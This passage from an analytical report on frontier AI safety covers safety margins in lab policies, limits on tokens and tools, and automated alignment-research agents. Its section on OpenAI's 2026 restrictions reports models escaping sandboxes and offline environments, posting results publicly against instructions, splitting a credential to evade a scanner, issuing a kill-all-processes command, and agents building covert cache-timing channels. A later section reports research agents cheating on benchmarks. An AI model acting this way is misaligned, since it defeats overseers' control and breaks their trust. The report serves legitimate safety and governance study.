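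Version 2.0 of the policy, published with that review, dropped the 6x buffer and stopped specifying 1% of compute for elicitation. Anthropic kept two triggers for a full assessment, which was required after either a 4x increase in effective compute, judged by automated tests in risky domains, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation. It measured the second trigger in calendar time because it had no metric for these gains. Anthropic said the old three-month interval had made teams put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones.

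The complaint was reasonable, but the longer interval needed a larger margin. If elicitation improves at 3x a year, six months of it is worth 1.7x. A new model could combine this with almost 4x more effective compute without triggering a full assessment. The total, nearly 7x, is more than the buffer Anthropic had just removed.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy still included a safety margin but didn't put a number on it. Evaluators had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in post-training methods that a moderately resourced group could use. If they couldn't show this, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic said the requirement included headroom in case someone modified the model through its fine-tuning service, or stole it in the months after the test. Staff also had to forecast informally how much elicitation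 would improve test results before the next round of testing.

Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy in February 2026, explaining that the thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A buffer is hard to use here because models have already passed the warning tests and nobody can say how far away the real threshold is.

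The July 2026 text, version 3.4, contains no numerical buffer in its main sections or its two appendices. Anthropic does use numbers to define its threshold for automated AI research, including a doubling of the rate of progress, but it gives no number for how far below that threshold to stop. In place of a buffer, the company publishes Risk Reports every three to six months that explain its evidence and why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

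A Risk Report can describe the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, so its evidence may be seven months old when the next report appears. At elicitation gains of 3x a year, that delay calls for a safety margin of 1.9x. The policy requires evaluation results for every model in a report, but it doesn't require testers to repeat old tests with newer scaffolds.

### Margins in the EU and at Google

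The EU's Code of Practice requires safety margins but doesn't set their size. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign it must define measurable risk tiers and apply them with suitable safety margins. These margins must allow for abilities that emerge after the assessment, under-elicitation, and people getting round the safeguards. Getting round the safeguards lowers D, the danger threshold.

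The Code also requires a company to repeat its full risk assessment if it can reasonably foresee that the reasoning behind its last one, including the margins, will stop being valid. Between full assessments, the company runs lighter tests at trigger points, which it can base on elapsed time, training compute, inference compute or a model's affordances. Inference compute and affordances are useful triggers because they can change a lot while the weights stay the same.

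Google builds its safety margin into the alert threshold for its early-warning tests. It sets the threshold so that a model should trigger an alert before it could reach a dangerous capability level between rounds of testing. If progress speeds up and the margin looks too small, Google can test more often or adjust the threshold. Google DeepMind (2025) kept these tests as the core of a broader risk assessment and said that it also applies some safeguards before a model reaches a dangerous level. Like a margin, these early safeguards reduce the harm if an alert comes late.

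### Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated network

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview show how quickly a result can change. In April 2026, the model completed The Last Ones, the simulated network attack described earlier, in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer checkpoint (a version saved later in development) completed it in 6 of 10.

If the success rate really doubled in about a month, a developer that tested twice a year would have missed most of the change. But ten attempts is a small sample. The 95% interval is about 7% to 65% for April and 26% to 88% for May. If both versions actually succeeded around 45% of the time, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%.

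Suppose a developer had set its danger threshold at completing half of the attempts. Based on the scores alone, it would have placed the model below the threshold in April and above it in May. If it had used the top of the April interval instead, it would have treated the model as over the threshold in April. An allowance for test error would therefore have covered the May result, whether or not the rise was real.

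The two counts also can't show how much of any improvement came from elicitation, since a newer checkpoint may have had further training. Both versions would have passed under Anthropic's 2023 rule, which required one success in ten attempts. That rule can also miss a capability, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all ten attempts about a third of the time.

### Fixed numbers or judgement

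In 2024, Anthropic could report that it had missed a deadline by three days and that one set of tests wasn't designed for a 6x buffer, because it had written down both the deadline and the size of the buffer. Under version 3.4, an outsider can still check whether a Risk Report arrives on time, but not whether the company kept a safety margin below a threshold. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund object that the new arrangements still rely largely on self-reporting and that Anthropic judges its own performance.

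A numerical margin set in advance is also harder to relax. When a model is finished and customers are waiting, the staff who judge whether the margin is large enough are under pressure to say yes. The 2023 policy did leave room for judgement, since Anthropic could conclude that a test was overly cautious and write a new test. But it had to pause training first and update the policy before continuing, so the change would have been public.

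The argument for setting the margin by judgement is that nobody knows the right number. Anthropic said it dropped its 6x buffer because the science of evaluation couldn't yet support confident predictions about how large the buffer should be. Specific methods also went out of date as research moved on. A single figure would be wrong for most dangers, since hacking tools may improve much faster than anything that helps a novice in a laboratory.

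Strict rules can also distort the tests. Williams and Freund relay Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. A fixed margin creates a similar incentive to elicit poorly, because a weak test makes the model look further from the threshold. Having an outside team run the tests could reduce this problem.

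The objections to fixed numbers are good reasons not to treat 6x as a measurement, but they don't justify leaving the number out. A developer can publish its assumed rate of improvement, the date of its next test and its allowance for test error, then revise them publicly when the evidence changes. An informed guess of 3x a year is specific enough for critics to dispute, unlike "sufficiently far".

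The developer can also check its guess by keeping an old model and retesting it with the latest elicitation methods. If the same weights perform 2.5x better after six months, in compute-equivalent terms, elicitation is improving at more than 6x a year. In that case, the six-month margin of 1.7x was too small, and the developer has to test more often or stay further from the threshold.

Improvements can also come suddenly. Changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. Developers should therefore retest whenever a new scaffold, tool or reasoning setting produces a large jump on any task, without waiting for the next scheduled test.

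## Limiting inference compute and tool access

If a model is too close to the danger threshold, its developer can limit its inference compute and tool access instead of retraining or shelving it. These limits reduce what anyone can get out of the model through the developer's system, so they lower a, the largest dangerous gain. They usually also lower r, the research gain. The band widens only if a falls by a larger factor than r.

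In the earlier invented example, a 5x research gain and a 20x dangerous gain gave a band from 20 to 50 units, so a 60-unit model was too dangerous to use. If limits cut the research gain to 4x and the dangerous gain to 8x, the band runs from 25 to 125 units and includes that model. If they cut the research gain further, to 1.5x, models become useful only at 67 units, and the 60-unit model is manageable but not much help. A developer can count a limit either as reducing a or as a safeguard that raises D, but not as both.

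### What each limit costs

The entries below are rough judgements about an agent that does alignment research.

| Limit | What research loses | Danger it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per run | Long searches and debugging | Attacks that succeed only with a large budget |
| Parallel copies | Independent attempts, tests of many settings at once | Agents that divide up an attack |
| Run length | Experiments that take days to finish | Time to look for a way round a barrier |
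| Memory between runs | Notes on what failed | Plans that carry over from one run to the next |
| Live internet | The newest papers, software and data | Attacks on outside systems, leaks |
| Code execution | Nearly all experimental work | Most hacking |
| Outside accounts | Publishing results, renting computers | Spending money, actions nobody can undo |
| Correctness feedback | Quick improvement on checkable tasks | Trial and error against a grader |

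Removing an agent's outside accounts reduces its usefulness the least, since a person can publish a result or rent a computer for it. Removing code execution reduces its usefulness the most, because the agent can then only suggest experiments. Most developers will want to keep code execution and restrict what the code can access.

A limit on run length is different from a limit on tokens. An agent that waits two days for a training job uses very few tokens, while a fast agent can use millions in an hour.

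Limiting memory can backfire. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so a scaffold that clears an agent's notes may also clear the rules it was following. The scaffold should repeat those rules at the start of every run.

Developers can limit feedback and still keep most of its benefit on some tasks. McFadyen and colleagues counted how many answers a model had to submit to get 90% of the benefit of resubmitting. With feedback, three were enough on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and five on TerminalBench, but Humanity's Last Exam took 13. A developer could therefore stop checking after five answers per run, with little loss on coding or mathematics. An agent trying to game the grader would get five guesses instead of hundreds. The limit wouldn't help against a real attack, because the attacker can usually tell from the target's behaviour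 whether the attack worked.

### A cap of 16 million tokens

Judging by the published curves, a cap on tokens per run would seem to hinder research very little. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the budget from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.27 percentage points to the score, so a developer that capped each run at 16 million would lose almost no coding ability. The same cap might reduce hacking ability a good deal, because all ten models tested on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

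AISI earlier found that agents solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. If the gain was even on a logarithmic scale, that is about 11 points per tenfold increase. Going from 16 million to 50 million tokens is about half of a tenfold increase on that scale (log₁₀(50/16) ≈ 0.49), so a 16-million-token cap would lower the success rate by nearly 6 points. The cap would also have stopped every completed attack on The Last Ones, which no model finished with a budget below 30 million tokens.

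The table applies the same calculation to the other benchmarks, using the growth rates given earlier.

| Benchmark | Points per tenfold increase | Estimated loss from a 16M cap instead of 50M | Largest budget tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI cyber tasks | about 11 | 6 | 50 million |
| FrontierMath | about 12 | 6 | 10 million |
| TerminalBench | about 9 | 4.5 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | about 6 | 3 | 5 million |
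| SWE-Bench Pro | about 1 | 0.5 | 30 million |

By this estimate, the cap reduces performance in mathematics as much as in hacking, and in command-line work nearly as much. If those tasks represent research, r and a fall by similar amounts and the band hardly widens. The case for the cap therefore depends on SWE-Bench Pro being the right stand-in for research.

The estimates for FrontierMath, TerminalBench and Humanity's Last Exam extrapolate well past the tested budgets, so they may be too high. The mathematics gain came between 1 million and 10 million tokens, which a 16-million-token cap would still allow. Some models had stopped improving by 10 million tokens, but the newer models, which a developer would be using, were generally still improving.

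The cyber figures also come from a separate set-up, in which models always learned whether they had succeeded. That difference probably doesn't explain the flat coding curve, because the gain on SWE-Bench Pro was 0.27 points with or without feedback. But the cyber figures may exaggerate how much a hacker gains from extra tokens when the target gives no clear sign of success. The cyber tests also covered a partly different set of models, including Mythos Preview, which is stronger than any model in the coding tests.

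The larger problem is that 16 million tokens may suit a coding task but is very little for a research project. When Kirgis and colleagues reran one of their research questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent spent $3,000 in just over two days. Even at $50 per million tokens, that is 60 million tokens. A developer that wants research on this scale has to allow many runs per project, which makes the cap on each run much less restrictive.

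### Getting round a cap with many short runs

An attacker can do the same. If an agent has a 20% chance of breaking into a system within 16 million tokens, three independent runs give it a 49% chance. Short runs don't replace a long one for an attack with many steps, since each new run starts from the beginning. McFadyen and colleagues didn't compare long and short runs on the cyber tasks, but dividing the budget helped least on the benchmarks where a model works in a persistent environment, as hackers do. A cap on each run therefore probably hinders long attacks.

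A per-run limit hinders users much less if the agent can carry notes between runs. The scaffold in that study condensed older text as it went, so a long run already consisted of many stretches joined by summaries. A user who pastes the last summary into a new run loses very little. An attacker keeps some progress even without notes, because a compromised machine stays compromised when the run ends.

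A token cap needs to cover the whole project, with a limit on copies of the model and some control over what passes between runs. One way to do this is to have a person or a monitoring system read the record and notes when a run reaches 16 million tokens, before the next run starts. A research team can pass this check by showing its work, while an attacker would have to disguise theirs. The reviewers' time could easily cost more than the run.

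### How a cap wears out

A cap set in tokens becomes less restrictive as models improve. On the cyber tasks that every model could solve, the newest model used about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest, released a year earlier. If total tokens fell by the same proportion, the newest model could get as far with 16 million tokens as the oldest did with 40 million. The developer would have to cut a 16-million-token cap to about 6 million to keep it equally restrictive. On SWE-Bench Pro, token use fell only to about 80%, so coding would still need about 13 million tokens. The original cap barely restricted coding, but the lower one would allow only about half the tokens coding needs.

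Newer models also make better use of large budgets, so a fixed cap holds research back more with each generation. Users notice and ask for more. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents roughly quadrupled between mid-August and October 2026, so a cap set in August would have been under heavy pressure by the autumn. A developer can prepare by writing down in advance what would justify a higher cap, such as a new cyber evaluation showing that hacking performance levels off at a budget below the current cap.

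These limits don't constrain someone who has stolen the weights, because the limits are software on the developer's servers. An insider with enough authority can also switch them off. The developer should therefore calculate the danger threshold both for users with the limits and for thieves without them, and use the lower one. In the example above, the dangerous gain is 8x only if the weights are secure. If a state could steal them and get the original 20x, the upper edge stays at 50 units regardless of the cap on customers.

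### Ord's argument about inference scaling

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord argues that the effects of extra inference compute depend on where it goes. If developers spend it on models in deployment, and performance depends heavily on it, the weights may matter less because anyone who downloads or steals a model also has to pay to run it. The first human-level models would have less impact because each copy would be expensive to run. Governments that regulate AI by training compute would have a harder time, because a model trained below the legal threshold could perform like a larger one.

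If developers use the extra inference compute in training, the effects are harder to predict. A lab could let a model reason at great length, train the next model on the results, and repeat. The improvement would be in the new weights, so a cap on customers' tokens wouldn't remove it.

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025), Ord argues that inference scaling in deployment would "somewhat lower" the importance of open-weight models and of securing closed ones. He added "somewhat" when he revised the February version.

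The cyber results suggest Ord was right to soften his claim. Someone who stole the weights would need machines large enough to hold the model, but at the average price AISI paid for its 50-million-token cyber runs, a thousand attempts would cost about $10,000, which a criminal group could afford. Ord's point is stronger for work on the scale of a research lab, because a thief who wanted to match the daily spending of OpenAI's heaviest users would also need a great deal of hardware.

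A later reply, *Beyond Training* (2026), accepts that inference can supply extra capability, at a cost sometimes comparable to that of a small training run. It describes an emerging view that training-compute thresholds remain useful for initial screening but are not enough on their own. It criticizes engineers for building tools to check and control inference without saying which rules the tools would support, and policy writers for proposing rules without asking which tools could enforce them. It sorts the tools into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how close each is to practical use.

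That division fits the 16-million-token cap well. The cap is the enforcement, the reviewer at the checkpoint does the monitoring, and verification means an outsider can confirm that the developer applied the cap. Outsiders would have reason to want this, since a token or dollar meter can be wrong even when its operator is honest, as Epoch AI's was in its Erdős tests.

### OpenAI's restrictions in 2026

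OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Staff asked it to improve a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly and told it to post the results only on Slack, the company's chat service. It found a significantly better training method. The benchmark's instructions told entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in, and then posted the method publicly.

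Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. A limit on run length would have prevented the leak only if it had ended the run in the hour between the discovery and the escape. A rule that ended the run when the model reported its result would have been more precise. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already copied the method, and several later records cite it.

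In another run, a scanner stopped the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into pieces that the scanner wouldn't recognise. Controls that approve one action at a time can miss this, because each step may look acceptable. OpenAI paused access, built tests from these incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. It then restored limited internal access. When OpenAI replayed earlier incidents, the monitor caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the misses low in severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model could reach on its machine, which did no damage only because it timed out.

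After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company stopped its frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI restored a restricted way to run code "fairly quickly" and then reviewed the other work case by case. It moved safety and alignment research to the secure environments first, which is the right order for a developer trying to protect its research gain. OpenAI estimated that monitoring inference takes about 20% as much compute as the inference itself. A team with a fixed amount of compute would therefore lose about a sixth of its agents' work, far more than it would lose under the 16-million-token cap on SWE-Bench Pro.

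OpenAI tightened the limits on Astra as its estimate of the danger rose. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. After confirming the level in September, it limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Such a limit does little to hinder alignment research, since few alignment projects need to break into well-defended systems.

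On 20 September a research model exploited a configuration error to escape an environment that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI's monitors noticed within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models.

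OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after that 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

OpenAI still keeps models in training off the live internet. They now use browsers and run code inside a stored copy of part of the web. OpenAI considers live access unnecessary for training and "most evaluation", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Alignment researchers would probably lose little from the same arrangement, provided somebody keeps the stored papers and software up to date. If the stored copy left out benchmark answers, agents also couldn't look them up.

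Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out. They escaped from virtual machines, which are meant to isolate an agent from the computer it runs on. They also found a way for isolated agents to exchange messages by altering data in a processor's cache and timing how long it took to load. A limit on parallel copies is meant to stop agents from working together, so it has to cover channels like this one. OpenAI fixed the flaws and found no route to the internet that agents could easily use without its monitors noticing, according to the company's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

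In a pilot review earlier in the year, outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research had also found a flaw in that monitoring that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes when The Straits Times reported on the review in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

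In November, OpenAI was still training without live internet access and holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. It plans to keep the internet restriction until better safeguards justify wider access. It hasn't published what those safeguards would have to achieve, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether OpenAI lifts the restriction because the risk has fallen or because its researchers want internet access back.

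## Building scaffolds and fine-tuning for alignment research only

A developer can build scaffolds, training data and tools that make a model better at alignment research and at little else, instead of limiting what everyone can get out of the model.

It is hard to make AI better at alignment research without also making it better at other research. Researchers at Anthropic have shown that agents can do one kind of alignment research well, but most of what they built would also suit other research.

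### How Anthropic's automated researchers work

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues described agents that train other models out of bad behaviour. The agents run on Claude Opus 4.8. For each kind of failure, such as deception, four agents first search the literature and write a shared survey of known methods. Five researcher agents then work on the failure in parallel, each repeating the same loop:

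1. The agent reads the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, searches the web and ranks a few candidate methods.
2. It writes up its first choice as a short paper, before it has any results to explain.
3. A monitoring model reads the training code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or learns from a stronger model. Another monitor checks that the paper matches the code.
4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
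5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result to a forum that all five agents read.

Each round starts in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what the agent has already tried. The run ends after 48 hours or when the scores level off.

Three to five public benchmarks measure each failure. For each benchmark, the program calculates how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method has closed:

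gap closed = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

The agents try to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%, and a method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero. The program also disqualifies methods that clearly lower the model's scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

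The table gives the result of the best method for each failure.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
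| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

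The leading method for every failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues then tried selected methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the improvement persisted. They also used an auditing tool called Petri to run simulated conversations designed to provoke the bad behaviour. The trained models did better in almost all of these audits. They are the best evidence that the improvements are real, because nobody used the audits to choose the methods. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

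The target models were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, and the team chose ones with plenty of room to improve. A further experiment came closer to a developer's real problem. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Opus 4.8 from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best data set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap on the Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet had optimised for those audits, which covered only the ten failures, so the model trained on its data may differ much more from the released one in other respects.

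### The comparison with 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap and the agents' best method closed 67%.

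Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison between people and agents. The people submitted written proposals, which the team implemented. They couldn't see a score and try again, whereas the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure. The scoring also puts first drafts at a disadvantage, since the total is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. All five human ideas for reward hacking scored zero.

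Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' results. Suppose all the methods were equally good and random error typically moved a score by 5 points. The best of 150 would then be about 13 points too high, and the best of four about 5 points too high. That 8-point difference is small compared with the gap on jailbreaks, but it would be more than half of the agents' 14-point lead on sycophancy. A fairer test would give people the same leaderboard and the same number of training runs.

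The difference in cost is more convincing. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, so five agents working for 6.4 hours each cost about $130, not counting the chips that train the models, while eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200. Chen and colleagues suggest that people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

The agents did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 that began with one of the researchers' ideas. Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, found that choosing a direction was where agents failed on open-ended questions. The difference probably comes from the feedback. In Anthropic's loop, the score shows within half an hour that a direction is bad, but a week of open-ended research provides no such signal.

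The agents also relied heavily on published work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one approach from a 2023 paper. When the team made agents propose more unusual methods, Petri audit results improved a lot for power seeking but got worse for sycophancy.

### Why the team chose tasks with a score

Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because public benchmarks already measure them. Benchmarks also make the work safer to automate, because an agent can't use a plausible argument to get its mistakes past a reviewer.

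Agents may cheat to raise their scores, however. The team's monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of those cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to evade detection.

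The approach also depends on quick experiments. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and each attempt to fix them could require a long training run. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than general capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

### Which parts are specific to alignment

The benchmarks, the agents' briefing and the subject of the literature survey are specific to alignment, but the forum, leaderboard, monitors, notes file and short training runs would work just as well for improving a model's coding. Other researchers have already assigned agents to raise models' general scores through post-training. Because Chen and colleagues published their code, anyone can swap in different benchmarks.

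Of the parts the team removed from the system, the literature survey seemed to matter most. On sycophancy, the agents closed 29.4% of the gap with the survey and 20.7% without it. Removing the forum lowered the result from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing internet access made no detectable difference. However, each figure comes from a single run, and the two starting points, 29.4% and 23.3%, differ by about as much as the forum appeared to add.

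The general-ability check doesn't limit danger either. It rejects methods that make the trained model worse, but a method that made the model better at hacking would pass. An attacker with stolen weights could reverse the scoring to reward compliance with harmful requests, although ordinary fine-tuning already removes refusals easily.

Alignment research overlaps closely with automated AI research, since an agent that can find a training method to reduce deception can probably find one to improve mathematics. The loop therefore probably raises r and the gain on general AI research by similar amounts. The alignment benchmarks are the part of the loop that favours safety, because they direct the agents' work towards alignment and are of little use to someone building a weapon.

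### The case for specialising

The simplest case for specialising AI in alignment research rests on the mundane obstacles Carlsmith lists, which are too little data and too little task-specific effort. He says he has no clever solution beyond doing the work. If these shortages are what holds alignment research back, fixing them should improve AI's alignment research more than its dangerous capabilities.

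The data shortage looks mild for measurable failures, since Sonnet 5 needed only 2,400 examples from simple templates and public data sets. It is probably worse for conceptual research, such as working out what it would mean for a very capable system to be under control, because experts disagree about which answers are good. Carlsmith proposes automating experimental alignment research first, then using it to test better ways of evaluating conceptual work. A developer could also pair safety researchers with engineers who build tools for them and fine-tune models on the researchers' corrections.

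Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny go further in Redwood Research's post on deferring to AIs. They want AI to become able to fully automate safety work earlier relative to more dangerous milestones. People could then hand the work to a weaker model, which is less likely to be scheming against them undetected and would have more time to do it before other risks arrive.

They expect AI companies to push hard on coding and AI research, where results are profitable and easy to check, and to neglect judgement on questions with poor feedback. They suggest, among other things, training on forecasting, games that require decisions under uncertainty, and tests of research taste, where scoring is possible but success takes careful reasoning. They would also pay experts for examples and corrections, even at the last minute. A developer could then measure which kinds of training carry over to safety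 research and scale those up. It could also push a narrow skill far beyond human level, such as proving theorems for a mathematical safety agenda, until some other skill limited progress.

Others are trying to improve models' conceptual reasoning, meaning reasoning about questions with no answer key, through elicitation alone. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski makes a related argument in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025). He worries that developers will accept "slop", output that looks right but isn't, as a solution to alignment and then build something far more powerful. He thinks safety researchers should therefore work on making models recognise what they don't know, apply their knowledge consistently and correct their mistakes instead of defending them. He would share such methods with the leading companies even though they would probably make AI more capable in general.

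### Shared bottlenecks and spillover

Critics reply that the same weaknesses hold back alignment research and general AI research. Models judge evidence poorly, struggle with messy concepts and are unreliable when there is no right answer to check against. A technique that fixes any of these for alignment would also speed up the development of more powerful AI, leaving less time for projects that can't be rushed, such as negotiating a pause or building ways to verify how much compute other countries use.

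The history of the prompt "let's think step by step" suggests that elicitation methods built for one field can also improve a model's work in others. The prompt began as a simple way to get better answers, worked on many kinds of problems, and helped lead to models that developers train to reason at length. Even if someone had introduced it as a tool for philosophy, its effects would have spread to other fields.

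One commenter on Demski's post estimated that each day of progress on useful abilities would bring a day of progress on dangerous ones. In his view, the main obstacle to dangerous superintelligence is AI's inability to understand complicated subjects correctly, which an anti-slop method would help fix. If so, safety researchers gain nothing by improving this ability sooner and might as well wait six months for better models. Another commenter had imagined a ratio closer to three days of progress on useful abilities for each day on dangerous ones.

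Demski accepts the spillover but doubts that the problem is a single race between safety and capability. A model that extrapolates badly can do very well on tasks people can easily test and fail abruptly on tasks just beyond those, so people trust it where they shouldn't. He would rather have faster progress with models whose errors people can see. That trade makes sense if companies will race anyway and false confidence is a major danger. It looks much worse if there is still a good chance of slowing down.

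Greenblatt and Stastny anticipated part of this criticism. They concede in their post that some general acceleration may be unavoidable, and they mostly advise against making AI more useful across the board because that would clearly speed up AI progress. They expect that training for particular skills can be quite specialised, but that improvements in alignment and wisdom will not be. This concedes a good deal to the critics, because judgement on hard questions is close to the centre of what Greenblatt and Stastny want to improve.

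The critics also argue that it will be harder to make AI trustworthy than to make it skilled. Before people hand conceptual research to an AI, it has to be good at the research and honest about its results. The critics expect more capable models to have the skill anyway, while developers still can't reliably prevent ordinary problems such as sycophancy. The critics therefore think the same effort would be better spent on alignment itself.

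Greenblatt and Stastny argue that a model with the right skills at a lower level of general ability is easier to trust. They also think somewhat more of the risk on the default path comes from AIs that aren't aligned, wise or competent enough than from scheming. But for a careful developer with months of lead time, they expect most of the remaining risk to come from scheming, which extra research skill doesn't remove.

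The case for specialising agents in alignment depends on the type of research. It is fairly strong where a benchmark can show whether a method works, because people don't have to trust the agent much and its output can itself make models less deceptive or sycophantic. The case is weaker for conceptual research, where people have to rely on the agent's honesty and judgement, and the skill involved is the one most likely to carry over to work outside alignment.

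### Measuring a differential gain

Experiments can partly settle the argument about spillover. A developer can test a model on separate sets of alignment research tasks, general AI research tasks, and dangerous tasks such as hacking, both before and after the specialised work. The token budgets should stay the same and the model's refusals should be off, as in the paired test described earlier. The developer can then convert the change in score on each set into a compute-equivalent gain.

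The figures below are invented, and each is the extra gain from the specialised work.

| Alignment research | General AI research | Dangerous tasks | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2x | 2x | The work was general elicitation, and the band is no wider |
| 2x | 2x | 1.1x | The band is wider for hacking but not for automated AI research |
| 2x | 1.3x | 1.1x | The gain is differential |
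| 1.1x | 1x | 1x | The work was specialised but achieved little |

The alignment set should include kinds of problem that the developer didn't train on. If the training covered sycophancy and deception, the test might ask the model to design an evaluation for a failure nobody has measured. The general research set should include tasks of the same form, such as running the loop with coding benchmarks in place of safety ones. Otherwise, a difference in results between the two sets could come from how easily a program can check the answers.

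The red team should get the specialised model and scaffold for the dangerous tasks, and time to adapt both. If fine-tuning lowers the model's score on these tasks, the developer should record a gain of 1x, because a thief might steal the old weights or undo the fine-tuning.

A test on one model can still miss spillover like that of "step by step", where someone else later finds a wider use for the idea. Before publishing a technique, a developer could describe it to a separate team, withhold the alignment data, and give the team a month to try using it for coding or hacking. If the team's largest gain exceeds the one in the table, it should replace it.

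Suppose a tenfold increase in training compute adds 20 points on every evaluation set, and specialised training adds 6 points on alignment research and 2 points on general AI research. Specialised training is then equivalent to multiplying training compute by 10^(6/20), or about 2, for alignment research and by 10^(2/20), or about 1.26, for general AI research. If automated AI research sets the danger threshold, the band between the useful and dangerous thresholds becomes about 1.6 times as wide. If the developer knows each gain to within a factor of 1.3, and the errors are independent, the band widens by a factor of between about 1.1 and 2.3, which is good evidence of a differential gain. If the developer knows each gain only to within a factor of 1.5, the range starts at about 0.9, so the band might have narrowed.

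Even a differential gain can bring danger sooner. In the earlier invented example, models become useful at 20 units and dangerous at 50. Suppose the newest model is at 5 units and base capability grows tenfold a year. The specialised work doubles the research gain and multiplies the largest dangerous gain by 1.26, but its spillover raises the growth of base capability to fifteenfold a year.

| | Without the specialised work | With it |
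|---|---|---|
| Useful from | 20 units | 10 units |
| Dangerous from | 50 units | 40 units |
| Months until useful | 7.2 | 3.1 |
| Months until dangerous | 12 | 9.2 |
| Months in the band | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The developer gets useful help four months earlier and has it for about six weeks longer before dangerous models arrive, but those models arrive nearly three months sooner. That is a good trade if AI can do most of the remaining safety work, but a bad one if the work is mainly negotiating treaties or building secure data centres, which take people a fixed amount of time.

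## Forecasting elicited capability before training

The dates in that last example depend on a guess about how fast base capability will grow. A developer needs a similar guess before every training run, because it can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. Once the model exists, somebody could steal the weights, and the developer's own staff may already be using the model.

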